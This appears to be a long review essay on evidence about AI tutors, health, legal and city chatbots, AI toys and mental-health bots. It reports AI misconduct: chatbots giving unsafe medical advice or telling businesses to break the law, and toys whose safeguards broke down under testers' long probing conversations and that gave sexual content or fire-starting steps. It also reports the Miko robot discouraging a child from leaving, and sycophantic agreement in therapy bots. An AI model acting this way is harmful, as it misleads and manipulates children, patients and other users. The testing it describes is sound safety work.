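The largest school trial of an AI tutor found a small gain that probably had little to do with AI. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades kept their usual remedial teaching, which sometimes included other software.

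Pupils in the chosen grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, which would move an average pupil to about the 52nd or 53rd percentile. This estimate includes pupils who left remedial maths as they improved. For a full year of active participation, the estimate is 0.14 standard deviations, the figure Khan prefers in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. That is a fair estimate of the whole programme's effect on pupils who stay in it, but the programme includes about half an hour of extra maths practice a week as well as Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low found that Khan Academy practice without AI produces similar gains.

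Nearly all the pupils (96%) tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Chalkbeat reports that many pupils sent off-topic messages or tried to talk the tutor into giving them the answer.

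Use was even lower in two trials of an AI reading tutor for younger children. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) report that nearly half of the children working on their own never opened the tutor, despite having scheduled time for it. Average use was between two and five minutes a week, while the provider recommends at least thirty. Adding a human helper increased use by one to four minutes but did not improve reading scores. Children who used the tutor tended to be stronger pupils already, so a school that buys one for its weakest readers may mostly help its stronger ones.

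Goblins did better by one measure, with half the pupils reaching two problems a week, but only 6% used it for half an hour or more.

Low use also limits harm. A tutor that a pupil uses for three minutes a week can hardly reduce how much that pupil learns. But Riley (2026) points out in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* that ChatGPT and similar general tools have no trouble attracting students, so low use doesn't limit the harm from those tools. Even if a school buys a careful tutor that gives hints, its pupils may still do their homework with a chatbot that gives them the answers.

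### What unlimited AI at home may do

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied that kind of use among 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county. The pupils chose their own AI tools, mostly general chatbots. After they started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and their time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores also fell by 24% on the high school entrance exam and 18% on the college entrance exam, and these losses took about two years to reach their full size.

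The researchers did not randomise who used AI, but compared changes in pupils' scores after they started using it with changes among pupils who never did. They assumed that both groups' scores would otherwise have followed the same path. However, losing interest in school might lead a pupil both to start using AI and to do worse in exams. The dates when pupils started using AI were also self-reported.

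The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The fall in monthly exam scores is 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 8th percentile. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging each pupil's marks over seven to nine subjects narrows the spread of scores, and that the loss is about half as large within single subjects. That would still be one of the biggest effects in education research.

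The pattern is consistent with pupils learning less because they used AI to avoid work. The losses were concentrated among the 81% of AI users who finished homework exceptionally fast with high marks. Those who used AI but took as long as other pupils lost little. The Decoder reported that pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, while those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%.

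UMass Amherst described a much smaller experiment in which one section of a course could use AI and another could not. Both sections did about equally well on paper exams taken without AI. Two sections are far too few to settle the question, but the result suggests that allowing AI need not lead to losses like those in China.

### Why the results differ

The studies compare AI with quite different alternatives.

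| Study | What the comparison group did | How the researchers measured learning | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain version | Practised with textbook and notes | Test in the same session | Lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor version | Practised with textbook and notes | Test in the same session | About the same |
| *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* | Attended an active-learning class | Immediate test | Higher |
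| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | Took the course without the assistant | Final grade | Lower, but uncertain |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Had the usual remedial maths | District maths tests | Slightly higher |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Used the same software without AI | Test a week later | Slightly higher in one group |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Never took up AI | School and entrance exams | Much lower |

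Tutors may help when they withhold answers. The Turkish trial partly supports this, since pupils who used the version that gave hints avoided the loss. But Khanmigo and NUMI also withhold answers, and they added little to ordinary practice software. Withholding answers seems to protect pupils from harm without teaching them much more. It may matter less for adults with an exam to pass, who have a stronger reason to learn the material than a twelve-year-old who may only want to finish homework. Fischer's students were such adults, and they did best with unrestricted access.

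What the tutor replaces explains more of the results. At Harvard, it replaced a class with a supervised lesson in which students still had to think. In Turkey, the plain version replaced the pupils' own attempts at the problems, which were the purpose of the session. The Chinese pupils who kept spending as long on homework lost little. They had not started out as better pupils, but they chose to keep working, so they may have differed in diligence or some other way. In Maryland, students who used the assistant were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructor fewer questions, though they too had chosen to use it.

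Who assigns the work also matters. Goblins pupils solved problems that their teachers had picked, and an older maths platform called ASSISTments has had strong results with small amounts of teacher-assigned practice. In Ghana, a maths tutor on WhatsApp produced gains of about 0.36 standard deviations when pupils used it in two school sessions a week. But Khanmigo was also part of compulsory sessions, and pupils practised more without talking to it much more. It is much harder for a teacher to make pupils ask good questions than to make them do problems.

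Some of the disagreement comes from the timing of the tests. The Harvard test came right after the lesson, so it didn't measure what students remembered a month later. In China, the loss in monthly exams was small in the first month and grew over the next five, so a short trial could miss a slow decline. Other trials test a human tutor and an AI together rather than the AI alone, with the human supervising the AI or receiving its suggestions. *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, describes trials of this kind.

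No one has directly tested any of these explanations. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, researchers can randomise which tool a student gets but not how the student thinks while using it. They also often have little record of that thinking.

### Which findings depend on old models?

GPT-4 used the wrong method on 42% of the problems in the Turkish trial, which a current model would rarely do on high-school maths. Any part of the 17% loss that came from bad explanations should therefore be much smaller now. The part that came from copying could be just as large or larger, because pupils who find that the answers are always right have even less reason to check them.

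There is some evidence that better models alone don't change much. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many studies, found no significant difference in learning between students who used ChatGPT-3.5 and those who used ChatGPT-4. Both models are now very old. In China, the estimated loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025, while the available models improved greatly. Strömberg and colleagues think students or teachers were adapting.

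A more accurate model would probably have made little difference in Maryland, where about 85% of the students with access never opened the assistant. A tutor that starts the conversation itself might help. In January 2026, Khan Academy set Khanmigo to open automatically on the exercise page, and later released the rebuilt version, which is active throughout practice. The Tennessee trial ended before that release, so its low usage figures may not apply to the rebuilt version.

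## What goes wrong when assistants give medical, legal or official advice?

An adult who asks an assistant about a bad headache, a point of law or a city rule usually wants the correct answer and plans to act on it. Withholding the answer can help a pupil learn, but it would be a fault in an assistant that gives this kind of advice. The assistant does harm when its advice is wrong or when the user misunderstands correct advice.

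Developers adapt general models for medical, legal and official advice to fix particular weaknesses. A health assistant can question a patient as a doctor would, a legal research tool can search real cases, and a city's chatbot can answer from the city's own rules.

### What gets lost between a chatbot and a patient

Many people consult a chatbot before they decide whether to see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a KFF poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Bad advice at that point can lead someone who should be in hospital to stay at home.

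Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 adults in the UK invented scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the last group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge.

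When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The group without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that these users had. The models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on their own, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the group without a chatbot.

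The conversations show where the right condition dropped out.

| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model receives the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Model talks with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% |

About 26 percentage points of the drop occurred because the model never suggested a relevant condition. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

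The models also made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

At least another 34 points were lost after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Participants had no medical training to help them choose among them. Of the conditions in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Pupils have the same problem when they have to judge a tutor's explanations without already knowing the subject.

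The participants were not ill, and each earned £2.25, so they had less reason to press for details than a frightened patient would. The chatbots were general-purpose products and are now very old. Newer models may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues doubted that higher scores on medical tests would necessarily help real users. Benchmarks such as MedHarm use ready-written queries, so they cannot detect what a patient forgets to mention.

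### Assistants that take a history

Doctors take a patient's history rather than rely on the patient to volunteer the right facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the gap that this closes the "preformulation gap". It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis a doctor made from the referral letter and history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

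Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) takes a patient's history. It runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no medical fine-tuning. Its developers wrote prompts that lead the conversation through set phases, from the main complaint to possible diagnoses. Before suggesting any diagnosis, AMIE summarises the history and invites the patient to correct it. The patient therefore doesn't have to know in advance which symptoms matter.

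*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 100 patients at a Boston clinic, up to five days before their urgent care appointments. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one under the study's safety rules. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that the physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats. In 90% of cases, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, which was taken from the patient's records eight weeks later.

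Assessors who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as the clinic doctors' and found its treatment plans similarly safe. The doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. However, the doctors had received AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before seeing the patient, so their diagnoses were not independent of AMIE's.

These are good results for a narrow group of patients. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and people whose main language was not English. Patients also had to use a computer, not a phone. The study had no comparison group, and many of the researchers work for Google. The results are weak evidence about unscreened patients who ask an assistant on their phone whether to call an ambulance.

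A larger trial in China did have a comparison group. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals to see a specialist directly or to first use an assistant called PreA, with or without help from staff. PreA, which runs on a small OpenAI model, asks about symptoms and writes a report for the specialist. When patients used it by themselves, consultations averaged 3.14 minutes instead of 4.41, and patients rated communication with the doctor 3.99 out of 5 instead of 3.44.

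Specialists scored PreA's reports at 3.69 out of 5 for helping to coordinate care, compared with 1.73 for the usual reports. But the usual reports gave only the patient's age and sex, so almost any summary would have been an improvement. Patients also spent about three and a half minutes with PreA, so it saved the doctors' time rather than the patients'.

Tao and colleagues developed PreA with patients, nurses, doctors and administrators. In a simulated comparison, it made better clinical decisions than the same model with extra fine-tuning on local medical conversations. They warn that real conversations from overstretched clinics can teach a model the shortcuts that busy doctors take. A tutor fine-tuned on classroom transcripts might likewise learn the shortcuts of overstretched teachers.

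Neither study measured whether patients got better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that did, in 16 Kenyan facilities, although its assistant advised clinicians rather than patients. Of the 9,691 patients who enrolled, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinicians had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the estimate favoured the assistant, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Reviewers found no sign that the assistant had caused serious harm. Because treatment rarely failed in either group, a real benefit would have been hard to detect.

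### Health advice with no clinician in between

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a consumer product, so nobody checks its advice before the user reads it. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 short case descriptions and had the assistant choose one of four levels of urgency for each (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). They tested each case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race or what relatives had said. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), the assistant advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone straight to an emergency department.

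That figure is based on 64 responses to only four descriptions of two emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one version of the asthma case, ChatGPT Health noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was rising, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated it as less serious because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It made no such errors in 128 responses to textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reactions. The assistant seems to have erred most often when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to develop.

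Details that should not have mattered sometimes changed the assistant's responses. In borderline cases, the recommended urgency shifted 13.3% of the time when friends or relatives had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when they had not. Doctors still considered most of the new recommendations acceptable. The assistant's crisis banner was more erratic. It appeared in all 16 versions of a case in which the patient had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none of the 16 after the researchers added normal test results.

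Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, object that the test did not resemble a real conversation, because the assistant had to choose a letter from A to D and could not ask questions. They gave the same 60 cases, without the variations, to six general models. On the four emergency descriptions, the models chose too low a level 17% of the time in the original format. The rate rose to 50% when the models could answer patients' messages in ordinary sentences.

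The higher rate came partly from the scoring. In every one of those free-text errors, the model told the patient to get care the same day, but the scale had no such option between "24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department now". The models also often asked the patient to check or report something that would decide whether to go to hospital, but the test allowed only one message, so it could not include the patient's answer. The objection is a good reason not to treat 51.6% as the rate at which the product misses emergencies. But it does not establish that ChatGPT Health is safe, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test that product because it was unavailable in their region. A same-day appointment may also be too late for someone whose breathing is failing.

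Their comparison gives little sign that ChatGPT Health judged urgency better than general models. It chose an acceptable urgency level in 80.0% of the 60 unvaried cases, while the six general models averaged 81.8% in the same format. Specialisation showed a clearer benefit in the Google assistant described in *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which did better than plain Gemini at personal health tasks. But 17% of its summaries had safety gaps, according to *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026).

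The choice of foundation model may matter as much as how it is adapted. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer general models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

### When a real case does not support the answer

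A general chatbot can invent a court case with a plausible name and date. Legal research companies tried to fix this with retrieval-augmented generation, so that the model would answer from real cases and link to them. LexisNexis even promised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reports the first preregistered test of AI legal research tools, meaning that the researchers committed to their methods in advance. Products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated less than GPT-4, but each still did so between 17% and 33% of the time. At the lower rate, a lawyer who asked five questions would have about a 61% chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer, assuming independent errors and questions as hard as those in the test.

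Both companies have had more than two years to improve their products, so these percentages should not be applied to current versions, but they do show that the marketing was wrong at the time. The tools may still have been an improvement for lawyers who would otherwise have used ChatGPT.

Retrieving a relevant document does not guarantee a correct answer, because the assistant can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose a lawyer asks whether a landlord can keep a tenant's deposit to pay for repainting after normal wear. The assistant searches for passages that resemble the question and finds a real case on this issue. But the passage it retrieves sets out the landlord's argument for keeping the money, which the judge rejects several pages later. The assistant wrongly answers "yes" and links to the case.

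A program that checks whether the case exists and whether the quoted words match the original would pass this answer. The lawyer would have to read on to the ruling to find the mistake. Even a passage from the ruling can mislead, because a higher court may have overturned that ruling or the case may come from a state with different law.

A link to a real case can also make a wrong answer more convincing. A lawyer who watches for invented cases may stop checking after finding the case in the database. If the argument then fails in court, much of the harm falls on the client, who never sees the tool.

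### New York City's business chatbot

An assistant can draw a wrong conclusion from a correct source. Wilkins's *Fight City Hall* describes how New York City's chatbot for business owners cited real city information about tips, then concluded that "you are allowed to take a portion of your worker's tips". Taking a cut of employees' tips is illegal there.

New York City launched the chatbot in October 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its digital services. According to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024), the city promoted it as a "one-stop shop" for business owners. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was meant to save people from searching through city rules.

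Reporters from the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY tested New York City's AI chatbot in 2024. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot could not correctly state the minimum wage and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who use Section 8 vouchers, a federal form of rent support. It also told users that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law prohibits. The reporters chose the questions, so their tests don't give an overall error rate. But these are ordinary questions for a business owner, and the answers were most likely to harm workers and tenants who had never used the chatbot.

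Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online and promised to improve it. The city made its warnings more prominent, with new wording that told users to "always double-check" the answers and not to treat them as legal advice (THE CITY, 2024). Andrew Rigie, who heads a restaurant and nightlife association, objected that the tool "defeats the purpose" if he has to ask his lawyers whether an answer is right, as TechRadar's *Faulty AI that told people to break the law* reports.

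The city later improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer. A narrower range can prevent errors, but it leaves business owners with fewer answers from a service meant to cover everything. Deployers can also have to pay for a chatbot's mistakes, as Air Canada did after its chatbot misinformed a passenger.

In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible budget cut. He put its cost at around half a million dollars, but The Markup reports that building its foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a notice saying that the "beta test has ended".

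### Why a tutor's safeguards can fail here

The rule that stops a tutor from giving away too much of an answer could hurt a patient. A tutor can reasonably wait for a pupil to attempt 1/2 + 1/3 before helping. But if someone with a sudden, severe headache asks what to do, an assistant that replies "What do you think it could be?" wastes time and gives no help. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study did poorly when left to choose among possible conditions.

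AMIE also asks questions before it answers, as a good tutor does, but it asks for facts that only the patient knows, such as when the pain began, and then does the reasoning itself. A tutor that asks "Is 2/5 larger than 1/2?" already has the answer and is asking so that the pupil does the reasoning. A developer who copies the instruction "ask questions first" from one product to the other has to change what the questions are for. A health assistant also has to stop asking questions and tell the patient to call an ambulance in an emergency.

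Giving the model a checked answer is a sensible precaution in a city's chatbot, where the best outcome is often for the user to receive that answer word for word. But in a tutor it can lead to answer over-disclosure, as it seems to have done in Khanmigo.

Telling users to check what they read also burdens some more than others. A pupil who checks a tutor's sum gets useful practice, but a shop owner who has to look up the law anyway has saved no time, and many patients cannot check a diagnosis at all. Lawyers can check more easily by reading the cited case, but only if using the tool leaves them enough time.

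Medical assistants also need a different test from tutors. Testing students without the tutor shows whether they have learned, but the decisions patients make with the assistant's help matter more than whether they could later diagnose the same illness alone, which few would care about. A product that fails its users can still get excellent scores if a health company tests only the model and not patients using it, or if a tutoring company tests students only while they are using the tutor.

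Some users need both kinds of help. A trainee lawyer needs the right answer for today's client and also has to learn to find it without the tool. The trainee may never learn to do the research if the tool always answers, but withholding every answer may leave the client with worse advice. The model often can't tell from the question which kind of help the user needs, so the developer or deployer has to find out who is asking and why.

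## What happens when children or people in distress use these assistants?

An answer that is harmless to most adults can hurt a four-year-old or someone with an eating disorder. Developers build most general models for adults and older teenagers. OpenAI, for example, bars children under 13 from ChatGPT. A company that puts such a model into a teddy bear or a counselling app has to adapt it for young children or people in distress itself.

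Young children are much worse than adults at judging what they hear, and Common Sense Media points out that they cannot reliably tell an AI from a real person. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, argues in its *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) that young children are trusting because their development depends on secure relationships with the adults who look after them, and that they may come to trust a toy in the same way. New York City could tell business owners to double-check its chatbot's answers, but a child who can't read can't follow that advice.

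Safeguards also tend to weaken in long conversations, which lonely people and children with a talking toy are presumably more likely to have. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), a report for the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, quotes this admission.

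Signs of a crisis can appear while someone is using an assistant for another task. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, according to his family's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. Even a product with a crisis check can miss these signs when other details are present. ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappeared after researchers added normal test results.

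### The Kumma bear

Kumma is a $99 talking teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. In 2025 it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though owners could pick another model on a website. FoloToy provided no recommended age or age setting. Kumma's model generated new replies, whereas Mattel's 2015 talking doll, Hello Barbie, was limited to thousands of lines that writers had prepared.

Murray and colleagues bought four AI toys and were able to test three: Kumma, Miko 3 (a small wheeled robot) and Grok (a stuffed rocket from the company Curio, unrelated to xAI's model). In short conversations, all three usually deflected questions about sex, drugs and violence, although Kumma tended to give some information first. Kumma also described where people usually keep knives, pills and matches. In longer conversations, of ten minutes to an hour, it discussed sex in explicit detail and raised sexual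 ideas the researchers had not mentioned.

Kumma, FoloToy's toy bear, gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match after the researchers had switched it to Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral. Much of the press coverage wrongly attributed all the bear's failures to OpenAI. Since models from both companies gave unsuitable answers in the same bear, FoloToy's own safeguards were probably weak. Curio's toy rocket kept to its limits even in long conversations. It may have used a similar model with better safeguards, since Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive children's data, but Curio doesn't disclose which model it uses.

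Much of what Kumma said would have been unremarkable between adults. Its sexual advice stressed consent and communication, and its answer about knives recommended asking a grown-up for help. GPT-4o seems to have been following norms suited to adults, and FoloToy had added nothing that reliably stopped it. This doesn't explain everything, because many adults would also object to a chatbot that keeps making a conversation more sexual.

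The researchers were adults who deliberately pressed the toys with questions. They acknowledge that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way, and they present the replies as examples, not as estimates of how often the toys give them. The tests show how Kumma could respond, but they don't establish that any child had such a conversation.

PIRG published the report on 13 November 2025, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models a day later (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). OpenAI said FoloToy had broken its policies, which forbid developers to use its services to endanger or sexualise minors (Veltman, 2025, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*). FoloToy's chief executive confirmed that the company had withdrawn its Kumma bear and the rest of its AI toys and begun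 a safety audit (CP24, 2025, *Sales of AI enabled teddy bear suspended*). FoloToy then put the bear back on sale after what it called "a full week of rigorous review" (Landymore, *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market*).

It is still unclear which model the returned bear used. FoloToy's website named Coze, a platform for building chatbots that is owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to Agence France-Presse's *AI teddy back on the market* (The Star, 2025). But Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 among the options on FoloToy's customer portal. In March 2026 FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, while OpenAI said that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Coze is the best-supported answer, but it identifies only the platform, not the model.

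FoloToy's bear, Kumma, improved after the company changed it. In December 2025 PIRG found that Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes. When PIRG tested it again for its November 2026 report, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. Outsiders can't tell whether a new model, a better prompt or a stricter filter made the difference, so other toymakers can learn little from the repair.

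### Other toys with the same problem

PIRG's later work suggests that foundation model developers often don't know who is using their models to build products for children. In December 2025 it reported that a plastic rabbit from the Chinese company Alilo would also discuss sexual topics. Alilo advertised the toy as using GPT-4o mini, but OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no traffic from the company's domain.

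PIRG then tried signing up as a developer itself and published the results in March 2026, as Landymore describes in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in under 15 minutes. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys described as running on Gemini.

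PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them, a panda from GoLabs and the Alilo rabbit, gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous household items. Their filters became less reliable as conversations went on, as Kumma's had a year earlier. Alilo had promised a detailed review after the first tests. Another toy, a robotic pet from Ropet, unexpectedly took photos of a researcher, even in a mode that Ropet says prevents new photos.

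A safeguard can also be triggered when it shouldn't be. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a BBC test in which a plush toy for three-year-olds answered a question about sex with a reply meant for someone at risk of self-harm. Nobody could find out who made the toy. The model or filter probably detected a sensitive subject and used the wrong script. Crisis advice written for adults is little use to a three-year-old in any case.

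Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated 27% of the outputs from three toys, including Miko 3, unsuitable for children. Testers deliberately look for problems, so the share in ordinary play is presumably lower. In November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. The groups and experts had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, many of them promoted for children as young as three even though the listing's age setting was 16 to 18. Ulanoff's *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (2026) reported that by 3 December Amazon was removing many AI toys and adding safety checks for new ones.

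### When a toy acts like a friend

A toy can affect a child by acting like a friend, even if it never mentions sex or knives. When researchers told the toy Miko 3 that they were leaving, it sometimes said goodbye politely and sometimes objected. When asked how it would feel, it answered, "I would feel very sad if you went away". When a researcher wanted to go and play with friends, it started a nursery-rhyme video. Miko 3 also gives children a daily bonus of virtual gems for coming back, and some of the activities it suggests need a paid subscription.

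Murray and colleagues couldn't tell whether Miko's maker had meant the video to keep children from leaving. An adult may recognise the sad reply as a design choice or a quirk of the model, but a five-year-old may think the robot will be lonely. Unlike imaginary friends, which depend on the child's own imagination, these toys answer back and are always available.

Children who become attached to an assistant can also be hurt when it shuts down. When the company behind Moxie, an $800 talking robot, went out of business, parents had to tell their children that they would no longer be able to talk to it. Few twelve-year-olds would grieve if a fractions tutor shut down for the same reason.

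There is little direct evidence about how these toys affect development. According to CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), University of Cambridge researchers watched children under five play with AI toys as part of a year-long project. They found that the toys could support language and communication but also misunderstood children, coped poorly with pretend play and reacted inappropriately to emotions. Murray and colleagues also mention a study in which chatbots improved results in primary-school English classes for foreign learners. They add that researchers see more promise in systems built for a specific educational goal than in the general chatbots inside today's toys.

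*‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media advises parents to avoid AI toys for children under five and to use "extreme caution" for children aged 6 to 13. That seems sensible for the youngest children, given how little anyone knows about long-term effects. The case against well-supervised use by a ten-year-old is weaker.

### Assistants for mental health

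Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, failed in much the same way as Kumma. Researchers had designed it around prepared responses. In a trial with about 700 women at risk of eating disorders, concerns about weight and shape fell more among women who used Tessa than among those on a waiting list. In 2023 the charity decided to close its human-staffed helpline but keep Tessa. That May an activist, Sharon Maxwell, reported that Tessa had advised her to cut calories and weigh herself regularly. Doctors give many adults this advice, but it can make an eating disorder worse. The charity took Tessa offline within days.

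NPR later reported that Cass, the company that operated Tessa, had added a generative AI feature. The charity said it had not known about or approved the change, while Cass said the contract covered it. The trial had tested the scripted version, so its good results were not evidence about the version that gave the diet advice.

A generative chatbot can do better with careful development and close supervision. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College had fine-tuned on conversations written with the help of mental-health experts. Nicholas Jacobson, one of the developers, told MIT Technology Review that an earlier version trained on internet support forums answered people who felt depressed by saying that it was depressed too, and that another trained on therapy transcripts picked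 up therapists' clichés.

The trial randomly assigned 106 adults to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. All had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Among those with depression, scores fell over eight weeks by 7.9 points with Therabot and by 4.2 points on the waiting list. Many news reports led with the Therabot group's drop of about half, but the waiting-list group improved by more than half as much without the chatbot. Anxiety symptoms and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot.

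A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people on it get no attention and know they are missing out. The trial also excluded people who were actively suicidal. Staff read Therabot's messages after it sent them and stepped in 28 times, or about once for every four users. In 15 cases a participant might have been at risk, and in 13 Therabot's reply was inappropriate and needed correcting. The results therefore support Therabot with clinicians monitoring it, and a company that sells a similar chatbot without clinicians can't claim the same evidence.

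Moore and colleagues (2025) tested models without such supervision in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. They first gave models short descriptions of people with different conditions and asked, for example, how willing the model would be to work closely with each person. The models showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression. Larger and newer models did not clearly show less stigma.

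In one study, researchers gave AI models messages that suggested suicidal thoughts, delusions or other serious symptoms. About a fifth of the replies were inappropriate, whereas human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. Chatbots sold or presented as therapists did worse than the general models. Some of the worst replies were factually correct. In one test, a user mentioned losing a job and then asked a question that would make a therapist suspect suicide risk, and a therapy chatbot supplied the facts but missed the warning sign.

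These tests used short exchanges and models that are now old, so current models may respond better. Moore and colleagues' stronger objection, which may also apply to newer models, is that good therapy sometimes requires challenging what a client believes, while a model trained to please its users tends to agree. This sycophancy can do more harm in therapy than in tutoring, because it can confirm a patient's delusion rather than leave a pupil with a wrong rule for fractions.

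### When a pupil tells a maths tutor something serious

Some pupils talk to AI about their feelings. McBain and colleagues (2025) found that 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked generative AI for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, reported in *Hand in Hand* (2025) that 42% of high-school students said they or a friend had used AI for mental-health support. Among students who had talked to AI for personal reasons, nearly a third had used a device or software provided by their school. That could mean ChatGPT on a school laptop, so the figure doesn't show how many confided in an AI tutor.

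Suppose a twelve-year-old working on 2/3 + 1/4 types, "I can't do this, I hurt myself again last night." If the AI tutor replies, "Which number do 3 and 4 both divide into?", it follows its system prompt but fails the child. Saying only that it can't discuss the subject may be worse, because the child has asked for help and been turned away.

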